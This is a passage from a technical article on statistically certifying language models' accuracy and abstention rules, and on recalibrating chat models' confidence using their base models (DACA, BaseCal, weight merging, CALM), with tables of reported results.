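Further tests point to instruction tuning as the cause. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. But additional training on text, mostly code, didn't have this effect on Qwen 2.5, which scored 0.168 afterward, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

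The researchers also added only part of the tuning to the base weights. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ are the two sets of weights, they tested

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.25, always with the same prompt. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in the bound.) For Qwen, the distance was 0.198 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25, beyond the released tuned model. Since the prompt never changed, the weights must be responsible.

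Models that can't sample from a distribution can often still describe it. GPT-4o's average distance from the target distribution was 0.52 when it made one choice per call, but 0.03 when it wrote down the probabilities in a single reply. Narrow samples are therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks information about the alternatives.

Jang and colleagues excluded factual recall from their study. This matters because a question about a lake has one right answer, so always giving that answer is ideal. The narrowing is harmful only when the model settles on a wrong answer, which a stability certificate can't detect. The lower sampling ceiling that Khalil and Mourad found in tuned models is at least compatible with such narrowing on factual questions.

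### Certifying a whole collection of prompts

Sixty-four samples from one prompt don't show how the model would handle another wording or another lake. To certify a success rate over a collection of prompts, we can draw a prompt from it at random each time and sample one answer. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to the average success rate over the collection.

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, did this with prompts built from knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a network of facts whose nodes are entities, such as people or drugs, and whose links are the relations between them. They used Wikidata5m, which covers general knowledge from Wikipedia, and PrimeKG, a medical graph.

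For Wikidata5m, the program starts at a chosen entity and follows a random path through up to five entities. It turns the path into a question about the last entity, picking a name for each entity and relation at random from those listed in the graph. The prompt also contains several possible answers and a short text about every entity on the path. In the harder version, the program shuffles the texts and adds "distractors", which are texts about related entities that don't help answer the question. For PrimeKG, the researchers wrote nine question patterns, including one for finding a drug that treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another.

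The certified quantity is the probability that the model correctly answers a random prompt from one such collection. Each certificate uses 250 prompts and gives a lower and an upper limit at 95% confidence. The study covered 50 collections from Wikidata5m and nine from PrimeKG. The average limits for some of the models, all from 2024, were:

| Model | Wikidata5m | Wikidata5m, distractors | PrimeKG | PrimeKG, distractors |
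|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

Distractors lowered the limits for every model and can also change which model looks better. On a fixed set of PrimeKG questions without distractors, Phi-3 14B scored 0.98 and Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.97. With distractors, Llama did better, although the two intervals overlap slightly.

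Each certificate has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so for any given model, two or three of the 50 Wikidata5m certificates could be wrong. The averages in the table describe a typical certificate, and the 95% confidence level doesn't apply to them.

The certificates cover comprehension rather than recall. Chaudhary and colleagues included the texts partly to make the models rely less on what they had memorised. A model can pass without ever having encountered a fact if it can work out the answer from the texts, and distractors can make it fail on a fact it has memorised.

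The study also can't show whether certificates still hold after instruction tuning, because none of the models it lists is a base model. The open ones are instruct versions of Llama 3.2 and two Phi-3 models, and the others are commercial chat models. The closest comparison is between each open model and a compressed version that stores each weight in 4 bits. Compression lowered the limits in most cases. For Llama 3.2 3B on PrimeKG without distractors, they fell from 0.80–0.89 to 0.73–0.83. If rounding the weights can lower the limits this much, we shouldn't expect a certificate to hold after further training without testing the model again.

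The method would work for both base and chat models because it needs only prompts and answers. To certify recall, we would remove the supporting texts, and the base model would need completion prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for defining random collections of prompts, so a team could write the collection once and run both models on it.

### Certifying when a model should answer

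Clopper–Pearson bounds can also certify an abstention rule. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested rules under which a model answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a person. The study covered eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA and stated its confidence as a number up to 100.

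Shen chose thresholds in the way described earlier, taking the most permissive one whose upper bound on the error rate stays within the limit. If a threshold lets the model answer $n$ of the 200 calibration questions and $k$ of those answers are wrong, the bound is

$$U = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\, k+1,\, n-k)$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. Trying many thresholds creates more chances for a lucky result, so the procedure divides a total allowance of 5% by the number of thresholds.

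With a limit of 20% errors, only three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark got a certificate:

| Model and benchmark | Questions answered | Errors among test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination received a certificate at the 10% error limit, although Qwen 2.5 14B made errors on only 8.2% of the ARC test questions. This is largely because the calibration set has only 200 questions. If a rule answers all of them and we test only one threshold, it can make at most 12 errors (6%) and still receive a certificate. If we test 20 thresholds, about the average number of confidence levels in the study, it can make at most 8 (4%).

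Shen also found a flaw in the data that could have produced false certificates. In the version of TruthfulQA that the study started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have passed any correctness test. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%.

Shen also set thresholds on ARC to meet a 20% error limit, then used them unchanged on TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it by 29.6 points. Its ARC threshold let it answer 96% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its error rate was close to the 49% it would have had with no threshold.

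The 30 points came from changing the task while keeping the same weights, so they don't measure how much a threshold would lose between a base model and its chat version.

### Linking the two certificates

A base model's certificate can say something about the chat version if we also know how different their answers are. For one question, let $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{chat}}$ be the two models' answer distributions and $A$ the set of correct answers. By the same total variation argument that limits the loss of coverage,

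$$P_{\text{chat}}(A) \geq P_{\text{base}}(A) - d_{TV}$$

If the base model's success rate is at least 0.95 and the distance between the two models' answer distributions is at most 0.10, the chat model's success rate is at least 0.85. The two models can receive different prompts, because the bound depends only on their answers.

Both bounds are estimated from samples, so either could be wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, both hold with a probability of at least 90%, and so does the conclusion. This is true even if the two estimates aren't independent. To keep 95% confidence overall, we could allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* splits its allowed error probability in half in the same way to certify two error rates at once.

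Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, proved a theorem of this form for image classifiers so that they could reuse a certificate after compressing a network. They ran the original and compressed networks on the same noisy copies of an image, counted how often the outputs differed, and subtracted an upper bound on that rate from the original certificate.

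Comparing language models requires one more precaution because their answers are random even when the input stays the same. Suppose two identical models each give one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The total variation distance between them is zero, but independent samples from them would differ 48% of the time. We could avoid this by using the same random numbers to sample from both models, so that identical models always give identical answers. The rate at which the answers differ is then at least the total variation distance, so an upper bound on that rate also bounds the distance.

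For a single question, the link costs more than a direct test. Suppose the base model gets 64 out of 64, and then 29 answers from the chat model all match paired answers from the base model. That bounds the distance at about 0.098, so the chat model's success rate is at least 0.856 with 90% confidence. Here is how this compares with checking the chat model's answers against the reference:

| Method | Chat samples | Certified success rate at 90% confidence |
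|---|---|---|
| Link to the base certificate, no differences | 29 | 0.856 |
| Direct test, all correct | 15 | 0.858 |
| Direct test, all correct | 29 | 0.924 |

The link also needs the 64 base samples. If the 29 chat answers match base answers we already know are correct, the chat answers are correct too, and the direct bound of 0.924 follows from the same data.

The link also subtracts the distance when tuning improves the model. If tuning raises the success rate from 0.70 to 0.90, the distance is at least 0.20, so the link can't certify more than 0.50.

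Ugare and colleagues certified compressed networks up to 4.1 times faster because compression rarely changed the networks' outputs. The average bounds on how often the outputs differed were about 0.01 or lower, and estimating a rate near zero takes fewer samples than estimating one near 50%. In their example, the same precision takes 41,500 samples for a true rate of 5% and 216,900 for a rate of 50%. Where the original network's bound was close to 1, reusing it had no advantage, so their algorithm certified the compressed network directly.

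Instruction tuning probably changes too many answers for this to be useful. In the sampling tests by Jang and colleagues, the tuned Qwen was on average 0.34 further from the target than its base version, so the two models' choices must have been at least 0.34 apart on average. By the same reasoning, the two Llama models' choices were at least 0.15 apart. Both distances are above the 0.10 in the example, although distances on factual questions could be smaller.

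The link could still save work if an outside auditor has certified the base model on questions that take experts hours to check and keeps the answers secret. A team could draw new questions from the same source and compare the two models' answers without knowing which are correct. The average distance between their answers would then limit how far the chat model's success rate could fall below the certified rate.

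## Can a chat model be recalibrated, and can its base model help?

A chat model can have a valid certificate and still report confidence that is far too high, and people who see it will trust the model too much. Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It makes the reported probability of an option with raw score $z_i$ proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. Sampling temperature uses the same formula, but here it adjusts only the reported confidence, so the model's answers don't change. A team picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled questions.

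If a base model is already calibrated, no other temperature lowers its loss by much, so the fitted value will be close to 1. Reusing that value on the chat model leaves its confidence almost unchanged, however overconfident it is. The team has to fit a new temperature on the chat model's own scores. For questions with two options, a temperature of 2.5 has this effect:

| Original confidence | Confidence at $T = 2.5$ |
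|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.94 |

When questions have two options, temperature scaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With more options, the ranking can shift a little, because it also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. Temperature scaling therefore corrects the general level of confidence but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

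Temperature scaling also works less well when nearly all answers have confidence close to 1. If the answers at 0.999 are right only 70% of the time, the rescaled confidence of 0.94 in the table is still much too high. A temperature of about 8 would bring them down to 0.70, but it would also lower the answers at 0.95 to 0.59. Rescaling can magnify the small differences between 0.999 and 0.9999, but it can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

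A temperature fitted on one set of questions may not work on another, even for the same chat model. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for a DPO-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice exam questions, the best temperature was 2.18, which reduced the ECE to 0.022. On Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, it was 0.53, which makes the model more confident. Using 0.53 on the exam questions raised the ECE from 0.178 to 0.251.

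### Fitting the temperature without labels

Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine, but if the base model is calibrated, it could help us recalibrate the chat model without them. We could choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this and found that it makes the chat model underconfident.

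The problem arises on questions where the two models choose different answers. Suppose the base model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, while the chat model gives B 95%. Raising the chat model's temperature can lower B towards 50% but never below it, because temperature doesn't change which option ranks higher. The closest match to the base model is therefore an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. Every such question pushes the shared temperature up, even if B is correct.

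Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, as long as the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an even share. With more than two options, it isn't always true. If the base model gives A 80% and B 20% on a four-option question, and the chat model gives them 48% and 50%, an even split matches the base model much worse than the chat model's original probabilities do. Still, the temperature of one Yi model kept climbing during training when they fitted it only on questions where the models disagreed.

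Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore fits the temperature only on the set $A$ of questions where both models choose the same option:

$$\min_{T > 0} \sum_{x \in A} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{chat}}^{(T)}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

On these questions the two models are right or wrong together, so the base model's confidence is at least about the right answer. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The average ECE values were:

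| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA beats the labelled method in three rows, probably because each subject has few labelled questions to fit on. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the two methods were nearly equal for Llama 3 70B, at 0.035 and 0.036.

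The reference model can be a base model other than the chat model's own. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used small base models from other developers. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, 0.078 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B. Better calibrated reference models reduced ECE more.

### Letting the base model score the answer

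DACA still starts from the chat model's own probabilities. In *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ACL conference, the base model's probabilities replace them. The chat model answers the question as usual. The software then gives the question and the finished answer to the base model and reads off the probability of each token in the answer. The confidence is the average of these probabilities over the $n$ tokens:

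$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This means running a second large model for every answer, although it doesn't have to write anything. A cheaper variant runs the base model only during preparation. Tan and colleagues run both models on the same questions and chat answers, save their final hidden states (the activations of the last layer), $h_{\text{chat}}$ and $h_{\text{base}}$, and train a linear map to turn one into the other by minimising

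$$\lVert W h_{\text{chat}} + b - h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

At inference, the method applies this map to the chat model's hidden states and passes the result through the base model's output layer to get token probabilities. The chat model still writes its answers from its original hidden states. Neither variant needs labelled answers.

The tests covered three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four sets of open questions, and MMLU. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE values were:

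| Dataset | Chat model's own probabilities | Base model scores the answer | Linear map | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Scoring with the base model gave an average ECE of 0.164 across all models and datasets. This was 43% lower than the ECE of stated confidence, the best of the other label-free methods that work on open questions.

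The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. On TriviaQA the method corrects almost all of the miscalibration, but on Natural Questions and SQuAD the error is still 25 to 30 points, and a temperature fitted on labelled data does far better. The plots that motivated the method show well-calibrated base models on TriviaQA. The method may do worse on the other datasets because the base models are less well calibrated there.

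Averaging token probabilities could also contribute. Suppose a chat model gives a wrong name of four tokens, and the base model assigns them probabilities of 0.10, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. The first token is unlikely, but the rest are easy to predict once it is given. The average is therefore 0.75, although the probability of the whole name is only 0.09. The theory that explains why base models are calibrated concerns the total probability of an answer's meaning, so it gives no reason to expect this average to be calibrated.

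Scoring with the base model has one clear advantage over rescaling because it can change how answers rank by confidence. On MMLU, it gave Llama 3.1 8B a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.180 for DACA, although their ECE values were similar (0.038 and 0.047). When ECE is similar, a lower Brier score usually means that confidence separates right from wrong answers better.

The linear map also carried over between sets of open questions. Fitting it on one dataset and using it on another left the ECE essentially unchanged on average, whereas doing the same with a temperature fitted on labels made the ECE 8.9 points worse. A temperature fitted where a model is mostly right will be too low where it is mostly wrong. The map captures only how the two models' hidden states correspond, so it doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way. Like the success of truth probes on both versions of a model,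 this result suggests that tuning leaves much of the base model's information in place.

### When the two models disagree

DACA and BaseCal both assume that the base model's confidence is informative about the chat model's answer. This assumption is easiest to defend when tuning has changed the style of the answers but not their content, and much less obvious when the two models differ in their factual knowledge or in the content of their answers.

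Take 100 questions on which the base model has 60% confidence and is right 60 times. The numbers here are invented:

| | Questions | Base model right | Chat model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Models disagree | 30 | 10 | 12 |

The base model is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions but not within either group. Where the models agree, the answer is right 71% of the time, because agreement is evidence of correctness. DACA brings the chat model's confidence to 60% on these 70 questions. If the chat model was equally confident on the other 30 to begin with, its confidence there also becomes 60%, although its accuracy is only 40%. The two errors nearly cancel, so the chat model's overall confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 62%. A single ECE for all questions would be low even though the confidence is wrong in both groups.

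If tuning had taught the chat model to get 20 of the 30 disputed questions right, its accuracy would be 70%, and DACA would leave it underconfident by ten points. BaseCal would do worse on the disputed questions. The base model gives 60% probability to a different answer on these questions, so for one-token answers it can give the chat model's choice at most 40%, even though the chat model would be right on 67% of them.

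The assumption works well if tuning has made recall worse. In the earlier invented example, the tuned model preferred a common but wrong figure for an obscure fact, while the base model gave that figure only a 20% probability. That low probability would be a useful warning. But if both models learned the same misconception from the same documents, the base model will confirm the mistake.

DACA may work less well in mathematics, since reward training can improve a model's mathematics a great deal. On MathQA, DACA lowered the ECE of a Qwen chat model specialised in mathematics from 0.152 to 0.075, while a labelled temperature lowered it to 0.030. For the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 14B, DACA did better than the labelled temperature, at 0.028 against 0.052. These results are compatible with specialised training making the base model a poorer reference, but two models are too few to establish it.

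Step-by-step reasoning creates another problem for BaseCal. The base model scores each token based on all the text before it. If the chat model's reasoning ends with "so the area is 1,250 square kilometres, which means the answer is", the base model will give 1,250 a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Tan and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work.

A team with a few hundred labelled questions can check the assumption by measuring calibration separately on the questions where the two models agree and those where they disagree. The published ECE values for both methods combine the two groups.

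### Merging the two models

We can also move the chat model's weights part of the way back towards the base model's, instead of consulting the base model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this for the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. The simplest version mixes the two sets of weights, with a share $\lambda$ from the chat model and the rest from the base model, as in the sampling tests by Jang and colleagues. The main results use a variant that moves the weights along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two gave similar results. Merging the weights needs no training and can run without a graphics processor.

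Hu and colleagues first measured what tuning had cost on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
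| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

The smallest Gemma was close to guessing, so its low base ECE means little. The 27B model is more informative. Its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48, close to the 0.52 that an always-certain model would have at the same accuracy.

The table below gives results for Gemma 3 12B at different mixtures. Instruction following is the score on IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. The last column is a safety score from ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, where higher is safer.

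| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.08 | 20.9% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The mixture at 0.4 is more accurate than either parent, and its ECE is less than half the chat model's. Hu and colleagues call such mixtures "sweet spots", which is fair on MMLU-Pro alone. But it follows instructions only about half as well as the chat model, and its ECE of 0.22 is still ten times the base model's.

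At 0.9, the model keeps nearly all of its instruction following and its ECE falls by 0.10, but this small step also removes about two thirds of the safety improvement from tuning (last column). Hu and colleagues reply that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't quite support this, since merged versions of Qwen 2.5 7B scored as low as 57.8 on the safety test, compared with 60.3 for the base model. And a company replacing its chat model with a merged one needs to know whether the merged model is less safe than the chat model.

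The trade-off is smaller in some cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, a 0.9 mixture of Llama 3.1 8B was slightly more accurate than the chat model and had an ECE of 0.074, compared with the chat model's 0.198. But merging always creates a new model with its own answers, so a certificate for either parent model doesn't apply to it.

### Retraining for calibration

The remaining option is to train the chat model further with calibration as a goal, as label smoothing does. Jin and colleagues propose a method called CALM, which keeps the model good at predicting the answers in a training set and, as far as that allows, makes its predictions on other inputs more spread out. These other inputs need no labels. CALM also replaces the single temperature with two adjustable numbers for each token in the vocabulary, one that multiplies the token's score and one that is added to it.

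The researchers trained four chat models on Alpaca and tested them on exam questions, the same change of domain that made the fitted temperature fail:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, mean and spread of three runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 66.8% to 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 44.7% to 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 59.7% to 59.0% |
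| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 59.8% to 51.6% |

The largest gain, for Mistral, came with an eight-point drop in accuracy and varied widely between runs. The results may also overstate how well the method works. Jin and colleagues tried up to twelve settings per model and kept the one with the lowest ECE. The scores they list for selecting that setting are identical to the final test results, which suggests that they used the test questions to choose the settings.

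When training and test questions came from the same source, a temperature fitted on labelled data gave a much lower ECE for two of the four models (0.022 against 0.175 for Llama, and 0.056 against 0.253 for Mistral). On open questions, training on one dataset and testing on another lowered the average error of semantic confidence from 0.085 to 0.067. That test used only 300 questions per model, so this difference could be partly due to chance.

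Spreading out the predictions also helps only if the model is overconfident. Chat models that reasoned step by step about school mathematics were underconfident, and more spread would make their underconfidence worse.

### What each method needs, and what it guarantees

| Method | Labelled answers | Access to the chat model | Base model | Training | Changes the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
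| Temperature scaling | Yes | Option probabilities | No | No | No |
| DACA | No | Option probabilities | Yes, possibly from another family | No | No |
| BaseCal, base model scores the answer | No | Written answer only | Yes | No | No |
| BaseCal, linear map | No | Hidden states | Yes, for preparation and its output layer | Only the map | No |
| Merging | Only to choose the mixture | Weights | Yes, same architecture | No | Yes |
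| CALM | Yes, in the training set | Weights | No | Yes, about two hours for 8B | Yes |

Most of these methods cannot be used on a closed chat model that returns only text. A team could have an open base model from another family score the answers, although Tan and colleagues tested only matching pairs of base and chat models. The team could also ask the chat model about its answer as if the user had written it, which needs only a second prompt.

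These methods improve confidence estimates but come with no guarantee. The evidence for each is a lower ECE on particular test sets. To get a guarantee, the team has to leave the corrected confidence values unchanged and apply a conformal method or a binomial bound to fresh labelled questions.

How much a correction helps certification depends on whether it improves the ranking of answers by confidence. For example, suppose an abstention rule for two-option questions answers only when confidence is at least 0.95. Scaling with a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.76, so the equivalent rule has a threshold of 0.76. It accepts the same answers and makes the same mistakes, so temperature scaling adds nothing to the certificate. BaseCal can change which answers pass, so it could let a system answer more questions at the same error rate.

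Luo and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both report that accuracy above a fixed confidence threshold rises after correction, but this doesn't show that the correction ranks answers better. If the correction lowers most confidence values, fewer answers pass the threshold, and accuracy among them can rise without any improvement in ranking. A fair test would compare accuracy before and after correction at the same share of questions answered.

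The team can also certify the corrected confidence scores. Suppose it finalizes the correction, then collects 200 new labelled answers with corrected confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, and 150 of them are right. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound, the team can certify with 95% confidence that at least 69% of such answers are right, as long as future questions come from the same source.
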